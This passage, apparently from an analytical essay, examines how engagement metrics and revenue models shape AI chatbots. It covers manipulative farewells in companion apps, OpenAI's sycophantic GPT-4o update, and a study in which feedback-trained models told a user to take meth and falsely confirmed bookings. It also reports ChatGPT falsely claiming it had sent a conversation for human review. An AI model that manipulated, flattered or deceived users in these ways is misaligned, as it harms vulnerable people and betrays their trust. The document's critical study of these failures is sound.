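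In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. In some, the chatbot accused the user of leaving too early. In others it claimed to need the user, and in a few it described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics. It is a mental wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the other companies intended these replies or whether the models learned the behavior in training.

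In one experiment, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative farewells kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the plain farewell.

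People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hook worked by making them curious, and the more forceful lines worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to complain. Many others stayed to be polite. In the 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had carried on after a manipulative farewell, 75% of those people had said again that they wanted to leave. The company would count all these messages as engagement.

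De Freitas and colleagues found that people sometimes resent this treatment, as a defender of the market would expect. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange with one of the farewells and asked whether they would stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to leave averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after a needy one ("I exist solely for you") and 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. People who saw either of the last two were also more willing to warn others about the app and to say that its maker deserved to be sued.

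The curiosity hook, however, scored 43, slightly but not significantly below the neutral farewell. People recognised it as more manipulative but were no keener to leave or complain. Customers' anger may therefore push companies away from crude tactics and towards subtle ones. Participants were reacting to an imaginary app after a single exchange, though, and people who met the same hook every night might well tire of it. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps tend to have very long sessions but lose many of their users in the long run.

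Young adults who had been in relationships with AI companions describe similar behaviour. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 of them and collected chat records from most. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study recruited these people because of their relationships with an AI, so their experiences are weak evidence of how a typical AI career coach behaves. But a coaching AI that develops a personality and a shared history with its user could use the same tactics in a form that seems far more natural, such as a question about tomorrow's interview.

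### An app whose regular users improved

However, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of benefit among 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Users answered short questions in the app when they started and again four weeks later. On average, they became more satisfied with their lives and relationships, slept better and left home on more days of the week. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0-to-10 scale. The researchers also checked whether the chatbot had inflated users' views of their own abilities, as a flattering one might, and found no change.

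People who used Ash on more days improved more. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction, after the researchers adjusted for people's starting points. The number of sessions and total minutes also predicted improvement in all four areas, but the number of messages did not. The last result matters because companies such as OpenAI present growing message counts as good news.

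Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that returning regularly may matter more than talking at length. Their results support this only in part, since total minutes predicted improvement about as well as the number of sessions. People who sent more messages also tended to improve slightly more, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. All these links were small, and no measure of use explained more than about 1.2% of the remaining differences between people in any of the four areas.

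A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. People often download a mental health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better a month later without it. The study also didn't randomly assign some users to open the app more often. Users who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep up a daily routine, so their improvement could explain why they used the app more.

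The study also included only people who were still answering questions in the app after four weeks, and they used Ash more than typical users did. Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that people may have dropped out because they were doing badly or because they felt well and no longer needed help. Retention rates and studies like this one leave out the second group, even though those are the clients who succeed.

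All four researchers have ties to Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Two work for the company, the lead researcher received a stipend from it for this work, and the fourth lists it among his sources of funding or other compensation. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the company benefits from a result that makes frequent use look healthy. The study is best read as a reason to run a randomised trial. It also shows that people can improve while using a coaching AI regularly, so it would be a mistake to treat high engagement as evidence of harm.

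### Heavy use and loneliness

Longer studies of companion chatbots have found the opposite pattern. Stanford University (2026) describes an earlier study of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. That study found that opening up to chatbots about personal problems left some users feeling worse. Researchers from the same laboratory have since surveyed 1,182 of the service's users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

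People who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to still be doing so a year later, and those who were still heavy users had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between heavy use and lower well-being. Heavy use in the first survey predicted lower well-being in the second only through continued use, and the effect was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

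Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. They also lost 63% of their original participants, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

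*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

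People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse results on all these measures, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so this finding is a correlation, like those in the surveys. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, for example. Van Swearingen and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that long conversations can increase the risk of bad outcomes, but it does not show that the conversations caused those outcomes.

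Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the general point that when someone grows more isolated while using an AI, the AI may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it or both. They add that repeated use may not reflect a settled preference, because earlier conversations can shape what a person wants from the next one. The link between regular use of Ash and improvement therefore doesn't prove that Ash helps people, just as the link between heavy use of Character.AI and loneliness doesn't prove that Character.AI harms them.

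Experiments that assign people to a chatbot or to something else avoid this problem. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes one in which texting a randomly chosen stranger helped new college students, but talking to a chatbot had no significant effect. Like the British trial of warm and cold AIs, this suggests that people who chat with an AI for company may usually get no benefit rather than suffer obvious harm, and mainly lose time they could have spent on something better.

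A company would have trouble detecting harm to users from its retention figures. In the Character.AI surveys, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start had much higher odds of still using them a year later, so a company with a retention target has an incentive to attract them. The chatbot may have comforted some of these people when they were lonely and kept others from their friends, but retention figures would not distinguish between the two groups.

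## How business measures shape training and safety decisions

A company has to choose how to train its model and which version to release even if its records don't show whether users are better off. People who expect harmful advice to be bad for business assume that managers will foresee a long-run loss and act on it, even when this week's figures look good. OpenAI unintentionally tested that assumption in April 2025, when it released a very sycophantic update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days.

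### How a rating reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepared updates at the time:

1. Engineers trained a new version to imitate good replies. They then had it write more replies, scored these with several reward signals and adjusted the model towards the high scorers.
2. They ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness.
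3. Expert staff talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
4. Safety testers looked mainly at whether malicious users could do harm with the model, and at how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide.
5. A small number of real users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live customers. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use.
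6. Managers decided whether to release it.

Companies can use users' approval twice, as a score in training and as evidence in the A/B test. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training makes the model more flattering, and users then approve of the result in the A/B test. The test can't correct the mistake because it relies on the same kind of rating.

How much harm this does depends on the weight of each reward signal. Suppose the model can give the bookkeeper a candid reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the candid reply 7 and the flattering one 5, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 4 and 8. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the combined score is

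score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings

With w at 20%, the candid reply scores 6.4 and the flattering one 5.6. At 40%, the candid reply scores 5.8 and the flattering one 6.2. The scores are equal when w is one third. If w started at zero, two changes that each added 20 percentage points would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the model favor flattery. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's accounts describe a similar accident but don't give the real weights.

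### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, combined several intended improvements, including to the model's memory, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the product, but nothing in the launch process measured either. Managers approved the launch based on the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

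The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company said that, as well as flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

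In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would probably help, since some people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still only a proxy for users' welfare.

The changes to the launch process may matter more. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem exactly. Previously, testers could express unease about a model's manner, but managers had no formal rule for letting that unease outweigh a favourable result.

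### What employees told the New York Times

A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a less flattering account of the same decision. Reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the version OpenAI released, which staff called HH. Retention was therefore part of the case for releasing it.

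The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But the employees' account suggests that people inside the company had correctly identified the problem before launch, and that managers could have asked them about it.

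Return rates became more important to OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its experiment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence. That link was a reason not to assume that a higher return rate was simply good news.

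Other warnings came from users. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. He asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress.

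An A/B test would probably not have revealed that distress either. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If a new version drove all of them away, the return rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slightly higher return rate among everyone else would hide the loss. Some of the people in distress were returning every day for many hours, which would have made the new version look better.

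When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a less sycophantic version from late March. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Flattery that nobody ordered

The evidence from April 2025 suggests that OpenAI encouraged flattery indirectly. Its engineers were trying to earn better ratings and make the model's personality more intuitive, and flattery turned out to be one way to earn those ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document setting out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, makes the stronger claim that companies deliberately built sycophancy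 into chatbots as their core feature.

The newsletter jasmi.news similarly attributes GPT-4o's obsequiousness to conflicts between safety and OpenAI's product goals, and between what users say they want from an AI and the replies they reward with a thumbs-up. OpenAI was able to make the model less obsequious, and eventually did, so its engineers had not lost control of it.

A fault can start as an accident and become a choice. Perhaps nobody chose flattery while training HH, but the managers who released it after testers objected accepted some risk of flattery. Restoring GG was more deliberate, because Altman had already acknowledged the problem. Better tests can prevent an accident, but they won't help much if managers see the results and decide that the product's other strengths justify the risk.

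### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on users' ratings could go much further wrong. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users, talking to the model and rating each conversation. The researchers then adjusted the model towards what had earned a thumbs-up and away from what had earned a thumbs-down. They repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising.

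Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, it told customers their tickets were confirmed or tried to talk them out of the trip. In conversations about politics, it agreed strongly with users no matter how extreme their views were.

In those tests all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made only some of them "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. When 2% were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them. In the best-known example, a fictional recovering addict called Pedro asked whether to take methamphetamine to stay alert at work, and the model told him he needed "a small hit of meth". According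 to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), it did so only when its memory indicated that Pedro depended on its guidance.

Arithmetic shows why training would lead to this. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to good advice, and the other two give one only when the AI encourages a bad habit.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the 2 | Total |
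|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone well | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages everyone's bad habits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Encourages only the two who like it | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The most harmful treatment of the two users produces the highest total approval, and the company sees approval rise from 98% to 100%. Micah Carroll, one of the researchers, told the Post that most users would see only reasonable answers and that only the company could detect the harmful ones.

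The company might not have caught the harmful advice with standard tests. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Adding conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began steering customers away from booking, which is harder to notice than lying.

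The experiment shows what this kind of training can do with certain feedback, but it doesn't measure how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions, and they describe as unrealistic one set-up in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the AI more highly. Their models were small by current standards, though larger ones from another family showed the same pattern. They argue that even a tiny minority of users who reward harmful actions would be enough to cause the problem. That seems fair, but a developer that mixed users' ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did, would give those few users less influence.

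Later evidence partly supports the result. OpenAI's update involved real people and a mild version of the same training signal, but it produced general rather than targeted flattery. Carroll told the Post he had known about the economic incentives but had not expected major companies to adopt such methods so soon.

A company can also make its model less reliable without using anyone's ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user had mentioned a belief about the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, gives one explanation. In its account, a model learns to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing if raters reward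 affirmation.

Companies may be able to avoid some of the problem by adding other goals, such as honesty, to their reward signals, as Anthropic did with the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested.

### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025, after OpenAI withdrew HH, a Canadian business owner named Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on his actions. He had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

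Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcript of more than one million words from Brooks and analysed it. He used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had built with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was special.

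OpenAI therefore had classifiers that could flag these replies, but nothing stopped ChatGPT from sending more of them. Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, and OpenAI has not said whether it was running them at the time. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he said the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". In April, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had likewise played no part in the decision to launch.

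The percentages come from a single extreme conversation. If the classifiers also labelled most ordinary chats as agreeable, they would be poor at detecting harmful ones, and agreement is harmless when the user is right. To set a useful threshold, a company would need to know how the scores differ between healthy and harmful conversations, which OpenAI was much better placed than Adler to find out.

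Brooks also did what the market argument requires of a customer. He realised that he had been harmed, knew which product was responsible and wrote to OpenAI with excerpts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's support team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about AI errors and a suggestion to press thumbs-down on bad replies. ChatGPT had also falsely assured him that it had sent the conversation for human review.

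So a user can trace a harm and still not reach anyone with the power to prevent it. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because it receives an enormous number of messages and having specialists read them all would be very expensive. A complaint filed in court in April 2026 and published by Reason (2026) alleges a similar failure, in which OpenAI called a woman's warning about a dangerous user "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. No court has tested these claims yet, whereas Brooks's emails are available to read.

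OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and worked with mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

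Many users disliked the change and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. In October, Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message, which declared a "Code Orange", linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

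OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% of users might be about 100,000 people, some of whom protested that GPT-5.2 was too cold.

Falling use may not have been the only reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI officials had found the model's harmful effects difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. The Journal also reported that staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users, and that the company had trained updates on millions of users' choices between slightly different replies. If so, users' tastes shaped the model through those choices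 as well as through the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in April 2025.

Lawsuits against OpenAI were also accumulating. A California judge had just consolidated 13 of them, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight more from state attorneys general in October. Some concern decisions made long before the sycophantic update. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week to launch GPT-4o in 2024. These are plaintiffs' accusations, but they concern specific decisions that internal documents could confirm or refute.

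### Whether the market corrected the mistake

Defenders of market discipline can cite OpenAI's response when users mocked its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company withdrew the update within days and then changed its launch process, without a regulator ordering it to. In August, it also replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, although this was bound to disappoint some customers. A company that cared only about the next week's usage would probably not have made either decision.

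But the flattery that OpenAI removed quickly was the kind users found ridiculous. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People readily share screenshots of replies like this, and correcting them pleases customers. GG's milder flattery drew far fewer public complaints, and OpenAI kept it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but it shows that the public complaints about HH had not drawn attention to the most serious problem.

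Customer demand also worked against safety. In August 2025, subscribers asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it despite knowing that the model had been linked to harm. Few people were still using the model when OpenAI withdrew it for good, so the company had much less to lose. Legal pressure and concern about users also favoured retirement by then, and nobody outside the company can say which reason was decisive.

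The case therefore supports the third premise for harm that customers complain about loudly. It suggests that a company may also act against flattery that customers enjoy, but late and with some backtracking. This is only one company's history, and it is unusually well documented. Firms that never published an account of their mistakes may have handled similar problems better or worse.

### Growth and the companies' stated aims

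Psychiatric Times overstates the case when it concludes that "whenever user safety and growth come into conflict, growth wins", because OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default despite complaints. There is more support for the weaker claim that companies are under pressure to put growth ahead of safety. In an early draft of their study of AI flattery, Cheng and colleagues argue more cautiously that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement.

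The companies reply that people return to products that help them. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Google told the Washington Post that it wanted to make its chatbot engaging by making it helpful rather than enhancing its personality. But at its May 2025 conference, it advertised that voice conversations with Gemini lasted five times as long as typed ones, a measure of engagement rather than help. Meta said personalisation helps people accomplish what they came to do.

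OpenAI has since restated its aims in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this guidance, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This could make a difference for the bookkeeper. If she asks for an honest opinion about her quarrel with her manager, the model should give her one, even if she would have given agreement a thumbs-up. If she asks it only to take her side, the model has to judge whether doing so serves what she values.

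A written rule can affect a release only if someone checks the model against it and can stop the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had a published rule discouraging sycophancy but no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the most sycophantic version of its model to everyone.

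## Revenue models and competition

OpenAI's managers released a flattering model in April 2025 partly because more people came back to it each day. What a returning user is worth depends on how the company charges. Suppose there are two versions of the bookkeeper's coach. The candid one gets her a new job in two months, after 100 messages. The agreeable one keeps her talking for ten months and 1,000 messages, and she never finds a job. Answering each message costs the company two cents. With some invented prices, the company would earn these amounts from her after paying for the messages:

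| Revenue model | Price | Candid coach | Agreeable coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $20 a month | $38 | $180 |
| Usage charge | 10 cents a message | $8 | $80 |
| Advertising | 3 cents a message, on average | $1 | $10 |
| Sales commission | $200 if she buys a course the coach recommends (a 5% chance with the candid coach, 30% with the agreeable one) | $8 | $40 |
| Institutional contract | $60 for the year, however much she uses it | $58 | $40 |
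| Payment by result | $150 if she finds a job | $148 | −$20 |

A company earns more from the agreeable coach under the first four revenue models and more from the candid one under the last two. The table leaves out recommendations to friends and any losses from harm traced to the coach. Different prices would change the amounts, but which coach earns more doesn't depend much on the exact prices.

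### Subscriptions and usage charges

A subscriber who sends 1,000 messages a month costs ten times as much to serve as one who sends 100, but pays the same. A subscription business therefore has some reason to keep conversations short. Like a gym, it makes the most money from customers who pay but rarely use the service. But a few more messages usually cost little compared with the value of a renewal.

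Suppose 90% of subscribers renew each month, so the average subscription lasts 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 months. If the fee is $20 a month and the company spends $5 a month answering each subscriber's messages, a subscriber is worth $15 × 10 = $150. Suppose flattery raises the renewal rate to 92% and the average subscription to 12.5 months. Flattered users may also talk more, but even if serving each one costs $7 a month instead of $5, each is worth $13 × 12.5 = $162.50. Flattery would stop increasing profit only if that monthly cost rose to $8.

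LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, argues that someone can pay for a subscription "and still be the product", because companies train their models on users' reactions. Its *Are you the customer, or the product?* gives three sample replies to a person who has made money for three months and wants to quit work to trade full time. One reply asks open questions and offers a daily check-in, and another praises the person's instincts. The third explains that three months is too short to tell skill from luck, and asks about savings, taxes and fees. A company can train on reactions to replies like these whatever its revenue model, though subscribers can at least stop paying.

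When a company offers a free version with paid upgrades, free users cost it money until they upgrade, so it gains from anything that gets them to pay. Someone who reaches her daily message limit during an upsetting conversation has a strong reason to pay at that moment, and the more attached she is to the coach, the stronger that reason will be.

A company that charges by usage earns more with every extra message. In the earlier example of a coach made harder to leave, a company that charged per exchange would take in 60% more from each session while the user benefited less. But the user also sees the bill. If an evening of grumbling about her manager costs the bookkeeper four dollars, she may ask what she got for it, which nothing prompts a subscriber to do.

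The two arrangements can also conflict within one product. A small coaching firm that charges a flat fee but rents its language model by usage has an incentive to keep conversations short, while the model's owner earns more from long ones.

### Advertising

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August and more than 100,000 by October. By then the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear in the free version and in Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the United States, but not in the more expensive plans. OpenAI says users of the free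 version can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

Google may also put ads in Gemini conversations. Dergarabedian (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, that the company was preparing them to make up for slower growth in the rest of its advertising business.

Before the launch, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would label ads and keep them separate from the answers. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps to this, nobody can buy a recommendation from ChatGPT, and advertising affects the advice only indirectly, through the company's wish for more visits.

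Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, decided in February to keep ads out of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, surroundings and habits, while a developer that runs ads would have a reason to want the conversation to end in a purchase. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled ads reward a company for getting people to stay longer and return more often, and that such incentives tend to spread once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Subscriptions also give it a reason to want people to return, and it has not ruled out changing its mind about ads.

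When advertisers pay each time someone sees an ad, a long conversation earns more than a short one. But OpenAI says that in most campaigns advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. An hour of complaints about a manager produces few clicks, so this mainly rewards conversations that come close to a purchase. OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Its system chooses ads using the current conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, the user's wider history. Someone who has used ChatGPT as a coach for a year will have supplied a lot of this information.

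So far, OpenAI earns little ad revenue per user. A billion dollars a year divided among more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The average understates revenue per user who sees ads, because in August ads ran in only about 40 countries and only on some plans. Even so, OpenAI would have been foolish then to risk many subscriptions for more ad revenue. That could change if ad revenue keeps growing.

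OpenAI's rules also keep ads out of many of the conversations in which people want coaching. Its *Ad policies* (2026) exclude ads where a user seems unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT or discloses a sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. If the filter works, OpenAI pays for the computing in these conversations but gets no ad revenue from them, so it has a slight financial reason to keep them short. This is the opposite of what critics of advertising usually fear. But OpenAI may still earn ad revenue from a lonely user who has grown attached to ChatGPT if that user returns to ask about something else, such as a recipe.

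The filter may not work very well. In *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model could recognise every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. OpenAI considers whether a subject is central to the conversation, and a passing reference doesn't necessarily keep ads out. If the bookkeeper mentions in one line that she dreads going to work and then asks about accounting qualifications, she might well see an ad for a course.

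Dieting is a harder case. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a measurement firm's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer it won through ChatGPT than it paid on average through paid search ads. Most people who see an ad for a slimming programme come to no harm, but the Tessa case showed that ordinary dieting advice can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and a person who asks for low-calorie recipes may not mention that they have one.

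OpenAI's ad rules have already loosened in places. In January, OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health during its test. The November restriction is narrower and covers sensitive conditions that affect the user, a relative or a close friend. OpenAI can also now approve American advertisers of dietary supplements, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. These changes somewhat support Anthropic's prediction, although OpenAI had said from the start that it would refine how ads appear.

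### Commissions

A commission gives the company a share of whatever a user buys on the coach's recommendation. If a $1,000 course pays a 20% commission, persuading the bookkeeper to enrol earns the company $200, as much as ten months of subscription fees at $20 a month. The company might have to return the commission if she got a refund, but she would seek one only if she decided that the course was a mistake. Many professional advisers who take commissions owe their clients some duty to disclose or avoid the conflict of interest.

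General assistants don't currently seem to behave much like salespeople, although the evidence is thin. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched for sales language in the first replies that older GPT models gave to 279 requests for buying advice. About 23% of the replies contained wording such as "recommend" or "best option", and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In tests from 2026, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in about 10% of its answers when the question contained a word like "buy" or "book", and in none when the question only asked for a recommendation. But counting phrases can't show whether the recommended product suited the buyer, and an assistant could steer people towards the wrong product without using any of these phrases.

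Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, five invented buying decisions twice, once with instructions to act as a truthful general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. In one, a buyer needed an office but might outgrow it after six months. One office had a six-month contract, and the other was cheaper but required a 24-month contract. The model went back and forth between the two as an assistant, but as a sales representative it recommended the 24-month contract and offered to secure it.

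Across the five cases, the sales instructions raised the number of replies that proposed a concrete next step from two to five, but the model clearly picked the best product only three times in each role. In four cases the sales version offered to do something it couldn't do, such as hold a venue. Five cases, each run once, can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how little a company has to change. Tannenbaum got these results without retraining the model or telling it to mislead anyone.

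Tannenbaum, whose firm has commercial ties to the AI sales agent Javo, cites his own separate field study, in which Javo turned 21.6% more of a website's engaged visitors into customers than a leading general-purpose model did. If that figure is right, the owner of a coach funded by commissions would give up a good deal of money by keeping it neutral.

### When an employer or insurer pays

When an institution pays a fixed sum per person, the company no longer earns more from long conversations or from renewals by individual users. It still wants the institution to renew the contract, so its incentives depend largely on how the institution makes that decision. If the institution looks at how many staff logged in and how they rated the coach, the company has the same reasons to flatter staff as before. In the table, the candid coach earns more from an institutional contract only because it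 sends fewer messages.

A large buyer can detect many harms from a coach that individual users would never notice. An employer with 10,000 staff could offer a coach to half of them, chosen at random, and compare sick leave or staff turnover between the two groups a year later. An insurer could do the same with hospital admissions. Losing one large contract would also cost the coaching company far more than losing one subscriber.

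The institution that buys the coaching acts in its own interests, and this is true of insurers as well as employers that want to keep their staff. An insurer saves money when a coach recommends walking instead of an expensive scan, but whether the member gains depends on whether she needed the scan. If she is likely to change insurers before an untreated illness becomes serious, someone else will pay much of the later cost. She also has little power to object, because the insurer is the customer.

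### Payment by result

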